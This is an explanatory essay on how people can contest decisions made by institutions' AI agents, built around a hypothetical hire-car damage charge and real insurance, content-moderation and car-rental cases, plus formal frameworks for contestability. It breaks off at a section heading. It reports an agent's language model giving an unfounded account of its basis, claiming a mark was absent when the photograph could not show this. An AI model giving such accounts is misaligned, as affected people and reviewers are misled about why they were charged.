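# Contesting decisions made by institutions' AI agents: who holds the records, and what affected people can obtain

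## How an institution's AI agent decides about a person, and who holds the records

An AI agent is a program, usually driven by a language model, that pursues a task over several steps and acts through software tools. Companies and public bodies have begun to use agents, alongside older kinds of automated scoring, to make or prepare decisions about people, such as whether to pay an insurance claim, close an account or bill a customer for damage. The institution is the company or public body the agent acts for, and it is responsible for the decision. The affected person is the person the decision is about (legal and technical writers often prefer "decision subject"). An adverse decision is a denial, flag or charge that leaves this person worse off. The notice is the message informing the person of the adverse decision, including any reasons given.

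A run is one execution of the agent, from the task it receives to the decision it reaches. A tool call is a request that the agent makes to other software during a run, such as reading a file, querying a database or charging a card. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) count both reading and writing as tool calls in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of research on agent security. Reading should count, because an agent that looks up the wrong contract can cost the affected person as much as one that charges the wrong card.

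### The hire-car case

In this hypothetical case, a British car-hire firm uses an agent to inspect returned cars. A software vendor sells the agent and runs it on the vendor's own servers. The vendor's software sends text and images to a third company, the language model's provider, and gets text back. One Sunday evening a customer parks her hire car, drops the keys in a box and goes home. The agent then runs as follows.

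1. Cameras at the gate photograph the car, and the firm's booking system sends the agent its task. The firm holds the photographs and the booking. The vendor holds the task message, a copy of the photographs and the agent's standing instructions, which include the firm's damage policy.

2. The agent makes a tool call to the firm's image archive for photographs from the start of the rental. Six come back, one of them showing the front left wheel at an angle, in the rain. The vendor's log gains an entry with the request and the names of the files, and the firm's archive keeps an entry of its own. The agent does not request the photographs from the previous hirer's return two days earlier, so they appear in neither entry.

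3. The agent calls an image-comparison model, which also belongs to the vendor. This model returns a box drawn around a mark on the wheel rim and a score of 0.81 for new damage, against a threshold of 0.75. Only the vendor holds the score, the threshold and the version number of the comparison model.

4. The agent queries the firm's contract database and gets back the clause on wheel damage, together with an entry that the customer declined the damage waiver. The firm holds the contract. The vendor holds the query and the exact text that came back.

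5. The vendor's software sends the photographs, the score and the clause to the model provider. The language model returns a paragraph: the mark is absent at pick-up, it is longer than the 25 millimetres the policy tolerates, and the customer is liable. The vendor stores the request and the answer. The provider stores a copy, which it deletes after thirty days, and it alone has the language model itself.

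6. The agent looks up the firm's price list and arrives at £260 for the repair and £120 for handling. The firm holds the list, and the vendor holds the record of which lines the agent picked.

7. The agent calls a payment service, which takes £380 from the card on the booking. The payment service, the firm and the customer's bank each have a record of the transaction.

8. The agent writes a half-page summary for the firm's files and a notice for the customer. The firm holds both.

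The notice has two lines: "We found new damage to the front left wheel of your hire car. We have charged £380 to your card."

That message is nearly all the customer sees. She also has a line on her bank statement, her copy of the rental contract and any photographs she took. She does not have the pick-up photograph, in which rain obscures the rim, and she does not know that there was a score or that it only just cleared a threshold. The notice names neither the vendor nor the model provider, so she does not know that they exist or that she could write to them. When she telephones the firm, the person who answers has only the half-page summary on screen, while the score and the full exchange with the language model are on the vendor's servers.

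Suppose the scratch was there before she collected the car. The previous hirer's return photographs would prove it, and the firm has had them all along.

### How an agent differs from a scoring model

Much of the evidence about contesting automated decisions concerns scoring models, which are simpler than AI agents. A scoring model takes a fixed list of inputs and calculates a number in the same way for everyone. A lender's model might use income, existing debts and missed payments to estimate the probability that an applicant will default, which a rule then compares with a cut-off. To dispute the result, an applicant needs to know which inputs the model used, whether they were correct, how the model weighed them and what the cut-off was. Lenders may well refuse to supply all of this, but the list is short and the same for every applicant.

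The steps an agent takes vary from case to case. Surapani and colleagues write that earlier software agents worked with predefined sets of actions, while newer ones turn a goal in ordinary language into a plan, choose their tools, read the results and revise the plan. If another customer's pick-up photographs were missing, the agent might fetch the record of the previous return and find the scratch there. A general description of how the firm inspects its cars would be accurate for both customers but would explain neither result, so each needs the history of her own run.

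The agent also retrieves documents, which become part of the basis for its decision. If the contract database returns last year's damage clause, the error appears only in the text retrieved at step four, not in the customer's input or the model's weights.

A scoring model produces a number that people or other software must turn into an explanation, whereas an agent writes its own explanation, often a fluent one. That explanation is also output from the language model, and nothing in the way the model works guarantees that it describes what decided the result. In the hire-car case, the model wrote that the mark was absent at pick-up, although the photograph was too poor to show whether it was there. A clerk who reads only the summary would not know that the photograph was unclear.

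Lenders update their scoring models too, but replacing an agent's model is also different, at least in degree. The language model that makes the judgments may belong to a company with which the institution has no contract, and the vendor can switch to a newer one without the car-hire firm noticing. A customer who complains in April about a charge from January may be complaining about a system that has since changed.

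Finally, several companies hold the data. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an international statement of AI safety research priorities, distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act. It describes responsibility for managing the risks as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, none of which can ensure alone that an agent is reliable. The statement is about risk management, but records are divided in the same way.

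Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties in layers: the human user or data subject, the operator that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the tools. In their scheme, every action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge by that person afterwards. They find that few documented deployments do all of this reliably. The hire-car customer fits the scheme awkwardly because the agent used her data and her card but took its task from the firm. Making an agent answerable to the person who instructs it may not make it answerable to the person it charges.

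In practice the two kinds of system mix. The constructed agent calls a scoring model at step three, and a firm can add a chatbot to a scoring model and call the whole thing an agent. With a real system, one has to check which component produced the decision and at what point, if any, a human approved it.

### Three deployments: a claim, an account and a bill

The clearest example of an agent among the documented cases is Project Nemo, which Allianz describes in *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing*. The insurer launched it in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims under 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in a power cut. Seven agents divide the work. A planner starts the run, and a cyber agent oversees data security. One agent checks that the policy covers the loss, another checks that the weather matches the claim, a third looks for signs of fraud, and a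 fourth works out the payment. An audit agent then summarises the others' decisions for a claims professional, who decides whether to pay. The process takes less than five minutes up to the human review, and Allianz states that by design it never automates the payout decision.

Nemo is an agent system in the full sense, with a human signing off at the end. The value of that sign-off depends on whether the professional opens the steps behind the summary or reads only the summary, and the company does not say which. If the weather agent looked up the wrong suburb, the mistake would reach the professional as one line among several. The company's account is also promotional and follows a claim that goes through smoothly. It describes a system that could deny a claim, but it includes no refusal and no sample of what a refused claimant would receive. The denials that people have fought in court,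 as in the American nH Predict lawsuit, involve predictive scoring.

In January 2026 Allianz announced that it was developing agents for motor and health claims with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The two companies are also building systems that log every decision, rationale and data source. Such a log would contain much of what a claimant needs to contest a refusal, but the insurer and its supplier would hold it.

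The best-documented case of a flag comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would hand more of its content enforcement to "more advanced AI systems" over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors, while keeping people to review some content. The new tools run on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Also in March, Meta notified Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business with her husband and had close to a million followers, that it had marked their accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review.

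The New York Times reported Hanson's case, and 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026) relayed it in Chinese. A Meta spokesperson told the newspaper that the new tools make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human staff and find 10 per cent more violations. Both percentages come from Meta, which also holds the underlying data. The spokesperson also said that older AI tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper had raised. If he is right, we can learn little about language models from those bans. The older tools were probably closer to scoring models, and a language model that only reads and labels a post is also close to one. A language model becomes an agent when it can look up the account's history, choose what to check next and close the account itself. It is unclear how much of this Meta's new tools can do, and a user with a disabled account cannot find out.

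Reports conflict on how large a role people play in Meta's account appeals. EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale* said people would keep a large role, but *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the only way to appeal is often more AI. *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (Karadeglija, 2026) described a Toronto woman who lost twenty years of Facebook memories and could reach only chatbots. These individual complaints cannot show how common the experience is. But the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, also has "due process concerns" about account bans, as *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026) reported in June. In Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026), board member Michael McConnell calls the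 decisions "not only inexplicable: unexplained".

Hertz has issued a real charge similar to the one in the constructed case. In late 2024 it began installing drive-through scanners at American airports, supplied by UVeye, a computer-vision company (Vision Systems Design, *From Clipboards to Cameras*). Cameras photograph the car on the way out and on the way back, and software looks for differences. *This Is What Happens When Hertz's AI Scanner Finds Damage* (Ismail, 2025) describes a renter named Patrick who returned a Volkswagen in Atlanta with a one-inch scuff on a wheel. Within minutes he received a $440 bill, made up of $250 for the repair, $125 for processing and $65 for administration. Unlike the customer in the constructed case, he could compare before-and-after images of the wheel, but he could not bring a person into the chat. The bill offered a discount for paying within seven days,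 while a reply to his email could take ten days.

Hertz's scanner is an image model that runs the same comparison on every car. It does not plan or decide for itself to consult a contract, so by the definition above it is much closer to a scoring model than to an agent. The House Oversight Committee (2025) wrote to Hertz that it was "apparently the only" American car-hire firm to send customers damage assessments without human review. At its rival Sixt, a member of staff must identify the damage as new before the firm can open a claim, as Ismail (2025) pointed out in *How to Stop Hertz’s AI Rental Car Damage Scanners From Screwing You*.

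Hertz replied, in The Autopian's *Customers Are Outraged With Hertz AI Scanners*, that live staff review the images whenever a customer raises an issue in the chat, and that the customer then hears the outcome "via the AI agent". The two accounts are consistent, since a person looks at the case only after the bill and only on request. The review does not always help the renter. In one case, a Hertz employee had looked over the car and found nothing, but the scanner flagged a tiny dent and the later human review upheld a $195 charge.

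Hertz also answered its critics by saying that more than 97 per cent of scanned cars had no billable damage, according to The Autopian. That figure shows how rarely the scanner finds damage to charge for, but not how often those findings are wrong, which is what a renter with a bill wants to know.

### Why it matters who holds the evidence

In these cases, the institution accused of a mistake holds the photographs, the scores and the log. It also keeps the money unless somebody proves the mistake, so it has little reason to look for one. *The Right to Explanation* (Dirutigliano and Baldini, 2025), which covers automated decisions in general rather than agents, uses the term informational asymmetry when people lack the knowledge or access to understand how a decision was made and whether it was fair. One cause it discusses is intentional opacity, where a company withholds the workings of a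 system to protect its intellectual property. The vendor in the hire-car case could give that reason for keeping its threshold secret. The paper adds that access to data is not enough for someone who cannot interpret it, and most customers would struggle to interpret a raw log of eight steps in a vendor's format. The asymmetry also extends beyond individual disputes. When United States senator Blumenthal (2025) wrote to Hertz about its scanners, he had to ask how accurate they were, how many charges customers had appealed, and in how many cases an employee had looked at the car and seen no damage.

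## What a person must be able to show to overturn a decision

Contesting a decision means arguing that it was wrong and that the institution should reverse it, whereas recourse means changing one's own circumstances so that a future decision comes out differently. A rejected job applicant might learn that one more internship would have got her an interview. She can look for one, but the advice is based on the assumption that the employer was right to reject her. The equivalent advice for the hire-car customer would be to buy the damage waiver next time, which would not recover the £380 already taken from her account.

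*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that research on explaining automated decisions has concentrated on recourse and neglected contesting. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) explains how the two differ. Both papers deal with machine-learning models that take a fixed list of inputs, so their conclusions need adjusting before they apply to AI agents.

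Recourse assumes that the person accepts the decision, trusts the advice, and can act on it by changing things such as her savings or qualifications. A person who contests a decision suspects a mistake, which puts her at odds with the institution, since it may lose trust or face a legal claim if she finds one. The facts that help her often concern things she cannot change, such as race or age.

Justifying a system as a whole is different from contesting one of its decisions. The developers and the institution have to justify the system by its record over everyone it judges. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time may be well worth using, but someone contesting its decision has to argue that her case is among the other 5 per cent. A good validation report does not settle whether it is.

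An explanation of why a system decided as it did may or may not help her. The photographs from the previous hirer's return don't explain how the agent reached its result, yet they would settle the dispute. Huang and Grote therefore define contestability by information rather than explanation. The person must have information she can use to demand that the institution revoke the decision, and they count a review, a correction or a rerun as revocation.

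### Enough for a review, or enough to win

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for how good the information must be. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, so that the institution should look again. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. Their own definition uses the lower, triggering standard, and they add that what counts as compelling depends on the law or practice in the field.

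In the hire-car case, the pick-up photograph would meet the triggering standard because the rain on the rim undercuts the agent's claim that the scratch was absent. But it does not prove that the scratch was old. The previous hirer's return photographs prove that, so they would meet the overturn standard.

The standard of proof determines who has to find the missing evidence. If the customer only has to raise a serious doubt, the firm must search its own archive, but if she has to prove the decision wrong, she must produce photographs she has never seen from someone else's rental.

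### Three versions of the right decision

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the principles of the institution that made it. The hire firm's principle might be to charge customers for damage that happens during their rental. Here y is 1 if the damage happened during this customer's rental and 0 otherwise. The firm cannot observe y directly, so it estimates the probability that y = 1 from features, x, which are measured facts such as what the photographs show. It charges the customer if that probability is above a threshold, τ.

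- The normatively correct decision follows the truth: d⋆ = y.
- The epistemically correct decision makes the best use of the features: d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here p(x) is the true probability that y = 1 for someone with features x. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.)
- The actual decision is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ stands for the features as the institution has them on file, mistakes included.

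The comparison model estimated a probability of p̂(x̃) = 0.81 that the customer caused the scratch. This exceeded the threshold τ = 0.75, so d̂ = 1 and the firm charged her. If the scratch was there before she collected the car, then d⋆ = 0 and the charge is normatively wrong. The charge is still epistemically correct if the photographs warrant a probability of 0.80, because that meets the firm's own standard, but not if they warrant only 0.60. By setting τ at 0.75, the firm accepts that about one in four customers who only just exceed the threshold did not cause the damage. Freiesleben and colleagues call this the inductive risk, and setting it is an ethical choice.

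A decision is normatively contestable if d̂(x̃) ≠ d⋆, and epistemically contestable if d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x). Two weaker levels concern the person's neighbourhood, the combinations of features within a small distance ε of her own. A decision is somewhere contestable if the model decides wrongly for at least one point in that neighbourhood, and the model is somewhere inaccurate if it gets at least one probability there wrong. If the institution has her features right, an epistemically contestable decision is also somewhere contestable, because her own features are in the neighbourhood. A model that decides wrongly at some point must also have the wrong probability there. Neither implication holds in reverse. Most models are wrong somewhere, so an error in the neighbourhood is a weak reason to reverse her decision.

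The framework does not cover challenges to an institution's principles, such as a student's claim that schools should not punish the use of AI in exams or a driver's claim that a threshold of 0.75 is too low. Freiesleben and colleagues accept this limit because most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court, and institutions find it awkward to reject arguments based on their own commitments.

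### Why the usual explanation tools fall short

Researchers have long hoped that explanations would help people contest decisions by exposing something that violates common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues test this hope on three widely used explanation tools. Even when they assume that the common-sense rule is correct, which favors the tools, they find that the tools reveal only an error in some similar case, not necessarily in the contested decision.

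A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the person's features that would have flipped the decision, such as "you would have got the loan if your income were $5,000 higher". The matching intuition, continuity, is that two almost identical people should get the same decision. If the model treats them differently, it must be wrong about one of them, but the explanation cannot show which.

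In one of the paper's counterexamples, each applicant has a single feature x between 0 and 1, and the true probability of repaying equals x. The lender approves applicants whose estimated probability of repaying is above τ = 0.5, so it should approve only those with x above 0.5. But its model estimates 2x for applicants with x below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for the rest, so it approves everyone with x between 0.25 and 0.75.

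An applicant with x = 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused. She learns that someone with x = 0.26 would have got 0.52 and been approved. (The paper uses 0.25, but that falls exactly on the threshold.) She objects that 0.2 and 0.26 are nearly the same, and she is right that the lender should treat both applicants alike. But it should refuse both, since their true chances of repaying are 20 and 26 per cent. Her refusal was therefore correct, and the model's mistake was to approve the other applicant.

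LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, samples many points around the person's features, records the model's output for each, and fits a straight-line formula to the results. The sign of each coefficient shows whether a feature pushes the score up or down nearby. The relevant intuition is monotonicity, for example that a higher income should never lower the chance of approval. Suppose the fitted line falls where the true probability rises. No rising function fits a falling line better than a flat line does, and the flat line's mean squared error equals the variance of the falling line. If LIME's formula fits the model with a smaller error than that, and the sampled features vary independently, some of the model's estimates nearby must be wrong. In the same toy example, an applicant at x = 0.6 sees that a higher x lowers her score. The model's estimates are inaccurate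 there, but it rightly approves her and everyone within 0.1 of her.

An anchor is a rule such that a model makes the same decision for nearly all nearby cases that meet it. Freiesleben and colleagues extracted one from a small decision tree trained on 800 of the 1,000 records in a German credit dataset. The rule required a certain checking account status and a loan term above 31.5 months, and the model refused all 83 training applicants who met it. They set this against a human rule that applicants with long loan terms but good savings deserve approval. Ten training applicants met both rules, so if the human rule is right, the model was wrong about some applicants like these, but that doesn't establish whether a particular applicant is one of them.

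A larger tree built from the same data refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted a request for 1,382. A bank would struggle to defend that. But the tree was right only 68 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent of applicants in the dataset were good risks, so a lender that approved everybody would have been right more often. The example illustrates a conflict but does not show how often one would arise in a competent model.

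Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactuals in discrimination cases. If an applicant learns that she would have got an interview had she been white, with everything else the same, that can be enough to demand that the decision be revoked. This does not contradict Freiesleben and colleagues, who deliberately set discrimination aside as an ethical ground. A decision can be unlawful even when the estimate behind it is statistically accurate.

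Getting the right counterfactual is difficult because many are true of the same decision, and an institution that chooses which one to release can choose a harmless one, a practice known as explanation hacking. Checking for discrimination also takes several queries. A model might still reject a non-white woman if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if she were a white man. Two such yes-or-no characteristics give three combinations of changes to test, and five give thirty-one.

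### Wrong input data and what-if queries

Freiesleben and colleagues find three kinds of evidence that can do more than point to a nearby error. The most familiar is proof that the institution had its facts wrong. Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its system overstates her debt-to-income ratio. The cause might be a clerical error, a wrong formula or an outdated figure.

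She needs to know what ratio the bank used and show that the correct one would have changed the result. She can show this with a what-if query, which asks the deciding system what it would have decided on different inputs. If she can prove that her true features are x, rather than the x̃ the system used, and the system decides differently on x, the decision is epistemically contestable. The proof assumes that the model decides correctly when its inputs are correct. An institution can dispute that assumption only by casting doubt on a model it uses for everyone else.

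If the bank had sent Aisha a counterfactual instead, the bank might have mentioned the ratio or something irrelevant. Huang and Grote prefer a simpler safeguard against such errors, in which the bank shows applicants the data it holds, asks them whether the data are correct, and runs the application again after any correction.

They see more use for what-if queries when the person suspects something other than a data error. She could then test her own hypotheses instead of receiving whichever counterfactual the institution selects. The number of queries would have to be limited, because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. She would therefore have to choose whether to test her most plausible suspicion first or spread her queries over different kinds of features to cover more ground.

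### Evidence the system never considered

A system can reach a wrong decision from correct inputs if it leaves out a relevant fact. Overruling evidence is information about features the system does not consider that would change the decision if the institution took it into account. A student whom software flags for cheating might produce dated drafts and handwritten notes. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model rates Yaojun, a vegan, at high risk of chronic fatigue. The model relies on a reasonable pattern, since vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the pattern does not apply to him.

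Freiesleben and colleagues support this ground with a theorem, from which they conclude that extra evidence never raises the expected number of normatively wrong decisions if an institution uses the best possible predictions. Their proof works for a threshold of one half, a restriction the theorem does not mention, and the claim can fail at the hire firm's threshold of 0.75. Suppose the photographs give each of 100 customers a 0.80 probability of having caused the damage. The firm charges all of them, 20 wrongly. New evidence then puts 50 customers at 0.90 and 50 at 0.70. The firm now charges only those at 0.90, 5 of them wrongly, and lets off the others, 35 of whom did cause damage, so its errors rise from 20 to 40.

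The argument still holds in a form that favors the customer. A threshold of 0.75 treats a wrongful charge as three times as bad as a wrongful escape. With that weighting, the weighted total of the firm's errors falls from 60 to 50. Further evidence can only release some of the people the firm has already charged, so the number of wrongful charges cannot go up.

The practical weakness is that the institution usually has no model that can accept the new evidence, so the person has to explain why it matters and negotiate with the institution.

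### Disagreement among equally good models

The remaining, less familiar ground for a challenge is that models can perform equally well overall but disagree about individuals. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and they call a collection of such models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The disagreement arises because building a model involves choices that the data do not determine, including the random numbers that start the training.

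Suppose the vendor in the hire-car case trains 100 equally good comparison models, and 62 would charge the customer while 38 would not. On her photographs there is one epistemically correct decision. If it is to charge her, 38 models are wrong, and if it is not to charge her, 62 are wrong. So a model drawn at random is wrong about her with a probability of at least 0.38, and nobody needs to know the right answer to say so. The general bound is

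P(d̂(x) ≠ d(x)) ≥ min{P(d̂(x) = 1), P(d̂(x) = 0)},

where the probabilities run over the arbitrary choices made in training.

Several assumptions stand behind the number:

- The firm has the customer's features right, so any disagreement comes from the models.
- All 100 models come from the same selection process and the same data and meet the same performance standard, and whoever draws the sample does so at random and without regard to her case.
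- The model that actually charged her is no better than another random draw. If the firm has good reason to think it superior, the bound does not apply to it.
- A sample of 100 gives only an estimate. Ordinary sampling error puts the true share of dissenting models between roughly 0.28 and 0.48, and the method tends to err on the low side.

Even then, the bound of 0.38 means that if the firm repeated its whole process of building models many times, at least 38 in 100 of the resulting models would misjudge her photographs. It doesn't show whether the deployed model is one of them. Agreement among the models also proves little, because all 100 could charge her, making the bound zero, and still be wrong.

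Freiesleben and colleagues count such disagreement among the grounds that can justify a reversal, and they want institutions to report it to the people concerned. But a firm could answer that most of its models would charge her, so disagreement makes a better case for human review than for an outright reversal. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of clinical models that conflict about the same patient, recommends automating only where the models largely agree and sending other cases to human experts. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that research has generally not tested how far such disagreement affects outcomes when a person signs off on the decision.

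### The errors in the hire-car case

The hire-car run offers several ways to go wrong, and they call for different proof.

| Possible error | Ground | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The booking entry says she declined the damage waiver, but she bought it | Wrong input data | Her copy of the contract |
| The database returned last year's damage clause | Wrong input data | The retrieved text beside the clause she signed |
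| The agent wrote that the mark was absent at pick-up, from a photograph too wet to show it | Wrong input data, created by the agent itself | The pick-up photograph |
| The scratch was there when the previous hirer returned the car | Overruling evidence | The previous return photographs |
| Equally good comparison models would score her below 0.75 | Model disagreement | The scores from those models |
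| The agent misread the clause and counted a 20-millimetre mark as too long | None of the three | The clause, the measurement and the agent's reasoning |
| The £120 handling fee is unreasonable | None: this disputes the firm's rule | The contract and consumer law |

She can prove only the waiver error from her own documents. In Freiesleben and colleagues' account, overruling evidence is something the person brings to the institution, like the student's drafts. Here the firm already has the evidence, so a right to submit it would not help her unless she could also find out that the photographs exist and obtain them.

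The misread clause is a reasoning mistake made on correct inputs, and it makes the decision epistemically wrong. Nobody could show this directly with a scoring model, so the framework compares models instead. But an agent may leave a written reasoning step that shows the mistake.

### Is contesting impossible without the record?

It is tempting to argue from missing records straight to helplessness. The argument runs:

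1. To overturn a decision, the affected person must prove a specific error.
2. Proving a specific error requires the record of the decision.
3. Only the institution and its suppliers have that record, and they do not release it.
4. Therefore the affected person cannot overturn the decision.

Whether the customer must prove a specific error depends on who bears the burden of proof, meaning who must supply the evidence and loses if it is missing. If a hire firm had to sue for its £380, it would need to prove that the damage was new, and a lost photograph would count against it. But because the firm can take the money from her card, the customer has to act to get it back.

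A person also doesn't always need the institution's record to prove a decision wrong. *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, compares two American cases that involved automated background checks, not AI agents. In one, the Red Cross turned down Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, for a job because the screening company ChoicePoint had confused her with a woman of the same name in Illinois who faced a drug charge. Taylor could see the charge in her report, so she knew what she had to disprove.

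Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move into her flat after an accident left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. The company CoreLogic told the building's manager that Mikhail had a disqualifying criminal record. He had never been convicted of a crime, and the report omitted the date, nature and outcome of any charge. The manager did not have these details either, so Arroyo lacked the information even to dispute the rejection.

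The comparison suggests that a person must know the accusation to overturn a decision, but can do without much of the record. The hire-car notice meets this requirement because it identifies the wheel. With her own dated photographs, the customer could win without seeing any of the agent's log.

Usually only the institution has the scores, thresholds and retrieved text behind a decision. Evidence of facts about the world may also exist elsewhere, such as in court files, in bank records or on a previous customer's phone. The law can also require the institution to disclose some of its records. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, already gives people a claim to all three kinds of evidence they identify.

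The argument also leaves out what happens after someone proves an error. ChoicePoint told Taylor that it could not change the sources its data came from. She found at least ten other companies with false reports about her, and one of them, PublicData.com, refused as a matter of policy to correct its records. Rubel and colleagues, drawing on the National Consumer Law Center, report that institutions rarely reverse a decision even after the background report behind it proves faulty. The conclusion should therefore be weaker. People without records depend on whatever evidence they happen to have, but even those who get records still need someone who is obliged to act on them.

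### Are human decisions any more open?

Many philosophers doubt that people should get a fuller explanation from a machine than from a clerk. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold automated systems to an unrealistic standard because they overrate human transparency. Experiments on "choice blindness" offer some support. Participants picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then secretly handed them the other picture. Most did not notice and gave sincere reasons for a choice they had not made.

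In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the argument to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, demanding more transparency from AI is a mistake. He grants the first premise but rejects the second. The hidden processes behind human decisions are fairly uniform and familiar, while those behind AI decisions vary and change quickly, so AI can carry different hidden risks even when it is no more opaque than a person.

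Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, disputes the comparison. People who give a reason tend to hold themselves to it afterwards. A clerk who says she charged for a mark because it was over 25 millimetres has committed herself, and colleagues can expect her not to charge for a shorter one. Peters argues that AI systems whose explanations come from a separate component do not regulate themselves this way. An agent is an intermediate case, because what it writes at one step becomes input for the next but has no effect on the next customer's run unless someone stores it.

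The double-standard objection is largely irrelevant to contesting a decision, because it concerns the inner causes of a judgement and none of the three grounds requires them. A customer can ask for the photograph a clerk looked at, the clause she applied and the sum she calculated, even though nobody can inspect her brain. Asking an agent for the same things applies one standard to both. Reports of disagreement among models are the exception, since nobody asks a firm to have 100 clerks judge the same wheel.

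Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, objects that a right to explanation would subject institutions to scrutiny that nobody applied to bank managers or actuaries. She proposes judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. Karlan and Kugelberg, in *No right to an explanation*, accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare to support a right. Both arguments are stronger against a right to an explanation than against a right to evidence. Even if an audit of outcomes found that the hire-car firm's scanner wrongly charges 3 per cent of customers, the customer would still need the old photograph to show that she was one of them.

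Another objection is that lay people could not use the information. To make his case, Yaojun has to know about iron in vegan diets, anaemia, its link with fatigue, and thalassaemia. Huang and Grote concede the point and suggest case workers, who would know the law, the field and the system, and would help people choose their queries. They compare the case worker to a doctor whose questions bring out what a patient would not have thought to mention. Some grounds for contesting a decision are also harder to use than others. Aisha can recognise her own debts without help, but a lay person would find it hard to judge whether 100 models are equally good. Case workers cost money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable.

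### When the institution does not want to be corrected

Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both sides want the same thing. A reliable borrower wants the bank to see that she will repay, and the bank wants reliable borrowers. They acknowledge that many real settings are adversarial but leave open who would supply the evidence and who would mediate in those settings.

The hire-car case is of this kind, because the firm keeps the £380 whether or not the charge was right. The firm says it charges only for new damage, but appealing to that principle works only if it would rather be consistent than keep the money. If the customer proves that an input was wrong, the firm can say the score was only one factor, and so avoid choosing between correcting the decision and doubting its model.

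The other grounds weaken too. A firm that assembles its own Rashomon set can choose models that agree with one another, or claim that its deployed model is better without saying why. A firm that answers what-if queries can run them on a different system from the one that made the decision. A firm that judges whether new evidence is sufficient can always decide that it isn't. The mathematics still shows which decisions ought to change, but only a court, a regulator or another outsider who can check the evidence can make the firm change them.

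### What carries over to an agent

The formal framework starts from a fixed list of features, but an agent's inputs are whatever it retrieved during the run, so x is partly the agent's doing. Wrong input data is still a ground for challenge, and it covers more, because the customer can dispute every document the agent fetched and every intermediate statement it wrote and then relied on. Overruling evidence is also still a ground, but its boundary is less clear. A scoring model cannot take account of a feature outside its list, whereas the hire-car agent could have asked for the previous return photographs and did not. The customer's complaint is then that the agent investigated inadequately, so they need to know what it looked for as well as what it found.

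The bound from model disagreement holds for any random process that answers a question with one right answer. It would therefore apply to repeated runs of one agent on the same file, if such reruns are possible, and could also apply to irrelevant changes in wording. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) tested language models that decide consumer complaints. These models are closer to agents than credit scores are, though they do not plan or use tools. Two versions of the same complaint in different styles got different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 per cent of the time, and the instability remained among rewrites that passed a separate check for factual accuracy. Averaging over three styles reduced the disagreement by less than one percentage point. If a complainant's decision flips in this way, the variation is evidence that the facts did not settle the result.

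The explanation tools work less well because they all rely on a notion of nearby cases, which is easy to define for incomes and loan amounts but hard to define for a bundle of photographs, contract clauses and emails. Asking the language model what would have changed its decision is a poor substitute. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that when language models suggested changes to reverse their own decisions, the changes were often so large that they would obviously reverse the decision. When the models aimed for small changes, the suggestions could be misleading. Telling the models to predict their own behaviour first did not significantly help. Answering a what-if query therefore requires running the agent on the changed inputs rather than relying on its prediction of what it would do.

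An institution could also build a substitute for the missing feature list. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026), a language model turns written policies into arguments for and against each possible decision, gives each argument a numerical strength, and extracts the facts of the case as named parameters. A user can then correct a parameter, change an argument's strength or add a missing argument, and corrections to the general arguments can carry over to later cases. In the hire-car run, "mark visible at pick-up" would be one such parameter, and the customer could dispute it directly. The agent in that run instead combined this claim, the measurement and the conclusion in a single paragraph.

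## What affected people say they need in order to contest

Philosophers and computer scientists have developed formal grounds for overturning a decision by working out what would prove it wrong. Researchers in human-computer interaction, which studies how people use computer systems, have asked what people would need if they had to contest one. Both groups agree that a person must learn the reason for the decision and the evidence behind it. Interviewees also ask for things the formal frameworks leave out, such as a reviewer who listens and someone who knows the procedure and will take their side.

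### Whom the researchers asked

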